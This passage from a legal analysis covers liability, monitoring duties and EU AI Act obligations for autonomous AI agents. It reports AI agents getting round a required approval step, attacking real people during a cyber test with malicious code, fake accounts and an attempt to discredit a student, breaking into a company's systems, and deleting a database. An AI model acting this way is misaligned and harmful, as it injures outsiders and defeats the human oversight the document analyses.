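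*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion on economic grounds. It argues that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, but that users should be accountable for risks they understand. Its main example is a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. On this view, a user's accountability should grow with their ability to make an informed choice, and developers should keep more of the responsibility for systems too complex for users to judge. This is an argument about what liability should achieve, though American negligence law already takes some account of what a defendant knew.

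### Is it enough to tell the agent to ask first?

Many careful users tell the agent something like "check with me before doing anything important". IMDA's group considered both this and watching the agent work to be reasonable measures for a consumer. The group was less sure how much of either to expect, because constant watching would be a heavy burden on someone who uses a general-purpose agent for many small jobs.

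The sentence is probably enough for a lay user with nothing better available. It usually isn't enough for a professional, because it relies on the agent to judge which actions are important, and an approval step built into the software doesn't.

Even a built-in approval step can fail if nobody is available to respond. A member of the Singapore group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering before releasing the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround and released the fix without approval. An operator who requires approval should schedule the task for hours when someone can give it, and make sure the agent stops if nobody responds.

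If an operator tests an agent's understanding of its limits beforehand, a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent will keep to them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 into simulated versions of a cyber test. The model frequently attacked outsiders, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

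### Employees and customers

If the plant manager ordered the supervisor to use the agent on the backlog, the supervisor can still be personally liable for carelessness under both English and American law. The order is not a defence in itself, but it affects what was reasonable. A supervisor with no training on the agent and no view of its permissions had little reason to suspect that it could stop a pump, but one who had watched it stop a pump last week should have refused, or at least objected. In practice the factory owner will pursue the employer, which is normally liable for its employees' negligence and has more money. In California, section 2802 of the Labor Code also requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by obeying directions, unless the employee believed the directions were unlawful.

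Suppose that company policy banned the agent from plant equipment and the supervisor used it there anyway. The policy is useful evidence for the factory owner because it shows that the company foresaw the danger and that staff had notice of it. But it doesn't settle the case, because a firm can set stricter rules for itself than the law does, and American courts generally treat internal policies, like published guidance, only as evidence. The policy may even hurt the company, because the factory owner's lawyers will ask why the agent's credential still worked on the pumps if the company knew enough to ban the use.

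A customer who switches on autonomous mode, a setting in which the agent stops asking for approval, has made a deliberate choice that the vendor can cite. Herbosch's reasoning supports holding this customer responsible, provided the vendor's warning explained the risk, for example by saying that the agent "may delete files without asking". IMDA's group doubted that vendors of general-purpose agents could always be so specific, since they may be able to say little more than that agents can act unpredictably. A vague warning does little to help the customer decide, particularly if the vendor's advertising promises that the agent can safely run by itself.

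An injured third party, unlike the customer, never saw the warning or agreed to anything. In that person's claim, the warning mainly proves that the customer knew of the danger, which makes the customer easier to sue. It may also help the vendor show that it took reasonable care, although the vendor still chose to offer the mode.

### The AISI test of July 2026

In the best-documented case of a dangerous task, the operator was AISI, which understood the technology better than almost anyone. In July 2026 it set agents the cybersecurity challenge of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other used an OpenAI model.

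In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas had warned that the code was malicious, and that the agent then tried to discredit him.

Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, cautions lawyers that no agent escaped from a sealed test environment in this case. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, whereas in three other cases described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models got online because an outside evaluator's system was misconfigured.

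| Choice | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its wording | AISI | In some runs a faulty prompt made the intended solution appear off limits |
| Stated limits | AISI | No specific instruction against using the internet or deceiving people |
| Internet access | AISI | On, so that agents could download tools |
| Filters against cyber misuse | Anthropic built them; AISI, as a trusted tester, could disable them | Off, to measure the model's full ability |
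| Live monitoring | AISI | General security monitoring only, which raised the alarm on 28 July |
| The model's training | Anthropic | The model attacked outsiders to complete the task |

Both organisations published further accounts on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined how the model's failure to act as intended contributed to the incident, but maintained that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". A claimant could cite these statements against the organisations that made them.

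AISI would have a respectable defence of its choice of task. Someone needs to find out what these models can do before criminals get them, and a test with every safeguard on would not show this. In England, the Compensation Act 2006 lets a court consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. AISI also says its settings were common practice among evaluators.

The internet connection is much harder to defend. AISI wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build a narrower alternative. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also gave no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, explaining that the need for one had not been clear with models trained to behave well. That explanation was arguable in July 2026, but it is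 no longer available to an operator who read the report in August.

AISI did better after the alert, stopping the runs and isolating the machines within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

Anthropic's liability depends on what its training could have achieved. According to Constantin, newer Claude models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the scenario. This suggests better training was possible, but not that it was available in July. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

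### Why a negligence claim would fail without damage

The maintainer would probably lose a negligence claim against AISI, however careless AISI may have been, because negligence requires actual damage and a narrow escape doesn't count. AISI found that some actions had a limited real-world effect but that none caused real-world harm.

The maintainer spent time on the matter and may have found it unpleasant, but English negligence law does not normally compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, such as unpaid hours, or for distress short of a recognised psychiatric illness. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had wrecked a user's computer, that user would have had damage to claim for, but would still have had to establish duty and causation.

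Other claims have different requirements, though none looks promising. The student could sue for defamation over the attempt to discredit him, but since the Defamation Act 2013 a claimant in England must show serious harm to reputation. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agent's actions violated its terms of service, and English courts can award a token sum for breach of contract even if the claimant suffered no loss. But GitHub would have to show that AISI was bound by terms that an agent had accepted when it opened an account.

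### When the operator commits a crime

Criminal law can punish an intrusion that does no damage. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to a computer if the offender intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers people who gain access intentionally or knowingly. California's Penal Code and Singapore's Computer Misuse Act also require knowledge for their basic access offences.

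An operator who orders an agent to break into a competitor's server is guilty under ordinary criminal law. Krook describes such a user as an accessory or conspirator, but a person acting alone would more likely be charged as the main offender, since a conspiracy takes at least two people and the agent is legally a tool.

The operator's liability is less clear when the agent commits a different crime from the one the operator ordered. Krook suggests that the operator is also liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw that it was possible. That relies on an older rule about accomplices, which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). In England, foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

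If the operator neither ordered nor expected the offence, there may be nobody to convict. In Krook's analysis, the user and the developer lacked a guilty mind, and the agent is not a legal person. Lawyers noticed the same problem after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, in 2026. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, thought the conduct would probably fall within the American statute if a human had done it, but that the 1990 Act might not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) warned that it was too early to say whether anyone had broken the law.

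In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five. Someone who knew that figure and repeated the test unchanged would be reckless in any ordinary sense. But an English jury could not infer intent from that knowledge alone, because the result must have been virtually certain. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 does punish recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised.

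Krook proposes to close the gap with offences based on recklessness, strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Recklessness is easier to defend than strict liability, because it would cover the operator who repeats the test but not the consumer who had no idea what an assistant might do. Strict criminal liability could convict that consumer too, if a court decided that everyone ought to know the risk.

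## Monitoring: who must watch the agent and how closely

Nobody was watching when the water company's agent switched off the pump, but that isn't negligence in itself. As with access, the factory owner has to name the missing precaution, here a form of monitoring that would have worked in time and was worth its cost. The owner's lawyers will still emphasize that nobody was watching, because a jury can easily picture someone in a control room seeing the pump stop and restarting it.

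*You're Only Liable Twice*, a post about English law on the lawyers' blog Technology's Legal Edge, suggests that a claimant could base a negligence claim on a company's failure to take precautions such as automatic monitoring or keeping the ability to turn the agent off. This is only a prediction, but it is likely to be right because monitoring is a precaution like any other.

### What each form of monitoring can prevent

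Monitoring includes approving an agent's actions beforehand, watching them live, receiving automatic alerts, reviewing records afterwards, and having the power to stop the agent. The time between the agent's action and the damage mostly determines which of these could have prevented a given accident.

Prior approval can prevent even irreversible damage, because the agent doesn't act until a person has decided. The approver can take as long as the task allows, but the requirement delays useful actions too. If a pump needs to start at 3 a.m. and the approver is asleep, the delay itself could cause a flood.

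Someone watching an agent live can only prevent damage that develops slowly enough for them to react. The deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so an engineer watching it happen would probably have been too late. But if flood water took forty minutes to reach the factory floor, someone who noticed the stopped pump within ten minutes could have restarted it and prevented most of the damage.

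Automatic alerts can work at the agent's own speed because software checks each action against a rule and can pause the agent if the action breaks it. IMDA suggests triggers such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated uses of one tool. If an alert doesn't pause the agent, the agent can keep acting until someone reads the alert and responds, so IMDA advises firms to choose the response to each type of alert in advance. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should halt the agent until a person has reviewed it. An alert can also come too late, as AISI's did in July 2026.

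Reviewing logs (automatic records of what an agent was told, what it did and when) can't prevent the first accident, but it may prevent a second. Sometimes the firm can also undo the first, so reviews need to happen before mistakes become permanent. IMDA's working group gave the example of a company whose staff check its agents' purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a contractual right to cancel any purchase within a week.

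All of these depend on someone having the power to halt the agent. Revoking its credential is often the surest way, because the connected systems then reject its commands whatever the agent's software is doing. But stopping an agent halfway through a job can do damage. If the water company's agent had switched off a pump to test it, halting the agent would have left the pump off. The company needs a fallback, such as returning the pumps to their old automatic controls.

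The companies around an agent are not equally able to do these things.

| Form | Connecting firm | Operator | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Decides which actions need it and who gives it | Approves steps in its own task | Builds the approval feature | Can train the model to ask, but rarely approves anything |
| Live watching | Can staff a control room | Can watch its own task | Possible if it hosts the agent | Sees requests to the model, seldom their effects |
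| Automatic alerts | Can set them on its own systems | Receives and acts on them | Builds them, and can run them if it hosts the agent | Can flag suspicious requests to a model it hosts |
| Log review | Can compare the agent's log with its own systems' records | Usually limited to its own task | Needs hosting or the customer's consent | Limited to its own service's records |
| Power to halt | Revokes the credential | Stops the task | Suspends an agent it hosts | Cuts off access to a model it hosts |

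A model developer sees less of an agent's work than outsiders might expect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, explains that the company cannot reliably link the separate requests a customer's software sends to the model into one session of work, and cannot see whether anyone at the customer's company reviews the result. Anthropic could not have known that a pump had stopped or that there was a factory downhill.

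The main duty to monitor the agent therefore belongs to the connecting firm, which can see both the agent's commands and what happens to the equipment. The operator shares this duty for the task in hand. The vendor's duty is to make monitoring possible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the industry has largely neglected this, leaving almost all oversight to users, who rarely get the tools to do it well. If a court follows the Singapore group and judges each company by what it controls, a vendor whose approval requests nobody can understand has failed to meet its own responsibility.

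### Singapore's graduated approach

In its governance framework for agentic AI, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and it doesn't recommend having a person approve everything. Singapore launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*, and has since revised it.

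The framework describes a range of human involvement. At one end a person approves every action. Further along, a person approves significant steps, such as writing to a database, or only critical ones, such as deleting the database. At the far end the agent works without approval and someone may audit its actions later. The firm chooses according to risk, and IMDA recommends reserving human approval for these kinds of action:

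- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision about someone's health care
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, payments and messages to outsiders
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain price.

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the framework's case studies, shows how this works in software. The agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which expires at the end of the session. Approval to run a type of command can last for the whole project, but the agent has to ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. Other platforms offer more than a yes-or-no choice. For example, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon Web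 Services lets a person confirm an action or take back control and change its details before it runs.

Under this approach, the water company's agent could sort alarms freely but would have to ask a supervisor before operating a pump. If no supervisor answered, the software would block the command, as IMDA recommends.

IMDA also advises firms to monitor the people who approve an agent's actions. An approver who almost never rejects anything, or who decides very quickly, may be approving without reading. Neither sign is conclusive, since a good agent's actions also rarely need rejecting. In a lawsuit, though, a log showing that the approver spent two seconds on the fatal pump command would be hard to defend.

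In its separate paper on liability, IMDA's working group thought a graduated system could help companies decide how much monitoring their duty of care requires. Using one would not give a company immunity, because even if it follows the system, it could carelessly put pump commands in the "no approval" category.

### How much monitoring the water company owed

Suppose the company could have paid someone $120,000 a year to approve pump commands at night, and that this would have cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. That would have reduced the expected yearly loss from $200,000 to $50,000. The $150,000 saving exceeds the approver's salary, so under the Hand formula a company that gives its agent the administrator credential has to pay for the approver.

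If the company has already bought the restricted credential, the risk is 0.2% and the expected loss is $20,000. Even a perfect approver could save no more than that, so under the formula the company doesn't have to spend $120,000 on one.

| Expected yearly loss plus cost of precautions | No night approval | Night approval |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator credential | $200,000 | $170,000 |
| Restricted credential | $60,000 | At least $160,000 |

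Broader access creates a heavier duty to monitor. A firm needs to know what an agent can do before it can work out how closely it must monitor the agent, and every permission the firm removes reduces the monitoring required.

Restricting access is the better precaution here, however. With the administrator credential and a night approver, the company's total is $170,000, nearly three times the total with the restricted credential alone. Even if the approver was awake all night, the factory owner could still argue that the company should have restricted access. Monitoring is a better defence when a company can't restrict access, for instance because the agent's whole job is to run the pumps.

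The calculation also depends heavily on how many of the commands that would cause a flood the approver stops. The approver has to stop 75% of them to bring the risk down to 0.5%. If the approver stops fewer than 60%, the saving no longer covers the $120,000.

### How well people supervise agents

The best available experiment suggests that people can do far worse than 60%. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous ones. It had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate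 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these figures, which it published to explain why it was making the automatic check the default setting. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a wrong approval would have no consequences for them. An engineer who gets three requests a night, about pumps she knows, would probably do much better. Anthropic's data weakly support this, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to pay more attention to bigger questions that come less often.

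If the water company's approver did no better than the testers, night approval would save about $27,000 a year, and the Hand formula wouldn't require it. An automatic check as good as Anthropic's would save about $178,000. These estimates rely on percentages from coding, which may not hold for pumps. Still, they give a claimant good reason to argue that the missing precaution was an automatic check, whereas two years ago the obvious candidate was a person. An automatic check doesn't make the person unnecessary, though. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a command to a working pump is surely at least as serious.

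When users review an agent's actions poorly, the product is often at fault too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without review, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, typically showing a command without its effect on the files. For example, a short command to run a script doesn't show the user what the script contains.

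Turning on automatic approval is not always careless, though. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something needs correcting.

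That may be right, but it's weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An operator who often stops an agent for being slow may still miss a command that floods a factory. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

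The same study offers some support for the graduated approach. Only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's models appeared irreversible, though Claude classified the actions from limited context, so the true share could be different. At that rate, a firm that required approval only for irreversible actions would ask its staff to make about eight decisions per thousand actions, few enough that a person could plausibly take each one seriously. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that what matters is whether they are in a position to intervene.

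Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising automation gradually destroys the skills needed to supervise it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of a highly automated plant lose practice and so are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and maintain the reviewers' skills in the underlying work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing their reviewers, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

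These findings matter legally because they make bad supervision foreseeable. A company that gives one employee 200 requests to approve each night can no longer claim it could not have foreseen that the employee would stop reading them.

### The Tempe crash and the "moral crumple zone"

Investigators and prosecutors have already dealt with a person who failed to watch an automated system. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

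The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the operator at that point. The NTSB also found that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

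NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and insufficient measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

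Uber had taken the second operator out of its test cars and deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. It recorded its operators on camera but, according to the NTSB, rarely used its ability to check on them. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be weakening live monitoring, removing an automatic safeguard and neglecting the logs. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

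Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. No court ruled on Uber's civil liability because the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The NTSB's ranking of causes would not have decided a civil case, because federal law keeps the Board's reports out of trials for damages.

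Visual Expert, a site on human perception and accidents, finds the ranking hard to understand because the NTSB accepts that people are very bad at passively monitoring reliable machines, yet treats one person's failure to do so as the probable cause. The objection is strong in general, but Vasquez is an awkward example because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and watching television is more than a lapse of concentration. A supervisor who tries to pay attention but lapses after six hours would be a harder case.

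A human supervisor can be blamed for an accident despite having had limited control over the automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that title. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

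A night approver at the water company could easily end up in that position. The company could show that a trained employee approved the pump command, and leave out the other 199 requests that night. This would usually gain the company little in a civil claim, since it would also be liable for the approver's negligence, but the approver could still lose their job or, if someone had died, be prosecuted. Blame matters more financially when the human is a customer. If a vendor's terms require the customer to review everything the agent does, a court that takes those terms at face value shifts the loss from the vendor that designed the review to a customer who could not perform it. To avoid this, a court has to ask whether the human had enough time and information to recognise the danger, and the power to stop it.

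### When offering to watch creates a duty

A vendor may owe the factory owner nothing at first, because the two are strangers. It can acquire a duty by offering to monitor.

Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a general rule of American law that California courts follow, someone who undertakes to protect a third party can be liable for doing it carelessly. The victim must show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the helper had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or that someone relied on the help. Like the rule on lending a car, this one covers only physical harm.

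In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a lighthouse went dark, and the tug's owner blamed the Coast Guard for failing to check the equipment. The US Supreme Court allowed the claim. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

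A vendor that advertises round-the-clock monitoring is in a similar position. Suppose the water company relies on that promise and cancels its own night shift, and the vendor's alerts then fail for a week without anyone noticing. The factory owner would have a good argument that the promise left the pumps less protected than before. The argument is much weaker if the vendor runs a few checks for its own purposes and tells nobody, since nobody dropped another precaution because of those checks.

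English courts also ask whether the defendant assumed responsibility or made things worse. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police attended an accident on an icy road, put up a warning sign and took it away when they left. A fatal crash followed. The UK Supreme Court held that, on the facts alleged, the police owed the victim no duty, because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it.

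These rules seem to favor companies that don't monitor. A vendor that monitors nothing makes no undertaking and creates no records for a claimant to use. American internet law once had the same problem. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A rival that did no screening had escaped liability in 1991. Congress reversed the Prodigy result in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, so that services could moderate without incurring liability for doing so. Section 230 concerns online content, so applying it to a vendor that failed to notice a stopped pump would be a stretch.

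Connecting firms have little legal reason to avoid monitoring. They already owe a duty of care, and negligence law judges them by what they should have known, so a firm that chose not to look can be liable for that choice. Monitoring is more likely to add to the liability of vendors and model developers, whose duty to strangers is uncertain. They can limit this risk by describing precisely what they check. For example, a developer that says it scans requests for signs of hacking has not promised to monitor anyone's pumps. A legislature that wanted more monitoring could protect companies that monitor in good faith, provided they act on what they find.

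### What directors have to oversee

Monitoring is also a matter for the board. IMDA gives an organisation's leaders, including its directors, the job of deciding what agents may be used for, how much data they can reach and how problems get reported upwards. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors who entirely ignore this kind of oversight can be personally liable.

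A Delaware judge wrote in *In re Caremark* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to ensure that their company has a system for reporting problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up such a system, or set one up and consciously ignored it. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and the *Caremark* judge called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a claimant to win on.

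In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, for failing to oversee food safety. Three people had died after the company sold products contaminated with listeria. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and never received warnings that managers knew about. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make a real effort to oversee it.

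Keeping the pumps running is as central to a water company as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell, the company in *Marchand*. If the water company's directors had never asked whether software agents could control the pumps, and had no way of hearing about near misses, a shareholder could use *Marchand* against them. They would be much less likely to be held liable if they had received regular reports, even if they had judged them badly. Under *In re McDonald's* (2023), a Delaware trial-court decision, officers have a similar duty within their own areas, so the executive in charge of the agents could also be sued.

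Shareholders would find it harder to hold directors liable for a lost database. After hackers used software from SolarWinds to get into its customers' systems, shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith and the company had not broken the law in the way that companies in earlier successful cases had. Directors whose agent deletes customer records would rely on that decision, at least where no statute required them to protect the data.

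Damages for a breach of the directors' oversight duty would not go to the owner of the flooded factory. Directors owe that duty to their company, and shareholders normally enforce it on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the water company. The board's minutes may still help the factory owner's negligence claim. Minutes showing that the board discussed the agent's access to the pumps and left the agent unsupervised at night would be strong evidence. Minutes that never mention the agent would hardly help the company either.

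## Oversight duties set by statute and regulation

Under negligence law, a jury decides after the flood how closely the water company should have watched its agent. A statute or regulation can set the duty in advance, and a regulator can enforce it even if nobody has suffered damage. The EU's AI Act sets such duties for AI systems specifically, though its main oversight duties don't apply yet. Older rules for computer networks, power grids and stock trading already apply, and they cover any software, including agents.

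### What the AI Act requires of vendors

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its oversight duties only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Usually the vendor is the provider and the connecting firm is the deployer. A firm that builds an agent for its own use has both roles. Consumers who use an assistant at home do not count as providers or deployers.

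Article 12 requires the vendor to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and let the deployer monitor the system.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". For the water company's agent, a stop button that left a pump switched off would arguably fail this test. The vendor must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. It can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to carry out, which it must describe in the instructions for use (Article 13).

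In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that vendors can meet Article 14 for agents, because agents may act too fast for a person to follow and may take irreversible steps. This is a fair objection to live monitoring, but Article 14 requires measures that match the system's risks and autonomy, so a vendor could respond by holding irreversible actions until a person approves them.

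### What the AI Act requires of connecting firms

The deployer's duties are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the full text, and the main duties would apply to the water company roughly like this:

| Paragraph | Duty of the connecting firm | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 26(1) | Take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions | Arrange night approval of pump commands if the instructions call for it |
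| 26(2) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Train the shift supervisor and give them the power to stop the agent |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | Watch for stopped pumps, in person or through alerts |
| 26(5) | Suspend use, and tell the vendor and the authorities, if there is reason to think that even proper use may present a risk | Switch the agent off after an earlier unexplained pump stoppage |
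| 26(5) | Report a serious incident immediately, to the vendor first | Report the flood |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the records of that night |

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so $10 million of damage to a factory would very likely qualify. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but California generally allows three years to sue over property damage. A firm that keeps logs only for the minimum period may have deleted them by the time the factory owner asks for them.

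A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The factory owner receives none of that money and has to bring a separate claim under national law.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks earlier. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

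The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

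If a vendor puts a system on the market before the start date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to units of the same type and model sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter to publicly owned water utilities.

An agent first sold in 2026 could in theory stay exempt indefinitely. But agents change constantly, and a vendor that replaces the underlying model twice a year would struggle to argue that the design had stayed the same. The amendments don't settle whether a new model counts as a significant change.

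Article 4 is already in force and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with their systems. Since the amendments, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, but a company that gave its night supervisor no training could still be in breach.

### When an infrastructure agent is high-risk

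RTR, an Austrian regulator, explains that Annex III covers AI used as a *safety component* in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent is therefore not high-risk merely because a water company uses it.

Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. The 2026 amendments added a fuller definition, under which a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

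The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on each side of the line.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, while separate safety systems keep working |
| Power | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Warning the control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several |
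| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets |

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the category "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A small difference can decide whether a system falls within it. The systems in both power examples detect trouble and leave a person to decide what to do, but the Commission distinguishes them by whether safe operation really depends on the system.

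The water company's agent is a borderline case. Clearing a backlog of alarms resembles managing trouble tickets, and a vendor would call it automation. But this agent could stop pumps, and its malfunction flooded a factory. The exception that brings automation back into the category mentions health and safety but not property, so the vendor might reply that the flood endangered only property. That argument is weak if anyone was working in the factory that night. The same agent with read-only access would be much more likely to stay outside the category, so least privilege may reduce a company's regulatory work as well as prevent accidents.

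Most of the accidents that have made the news would not fall under the EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems. For example, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was maintaining software for car rental firms, which is not a high-risk use listed in Annex III. Even if this had happened in Europe, Article 26 would probably not have required anyone to monitor the agent.

### General-purpose agents and becoming a provider

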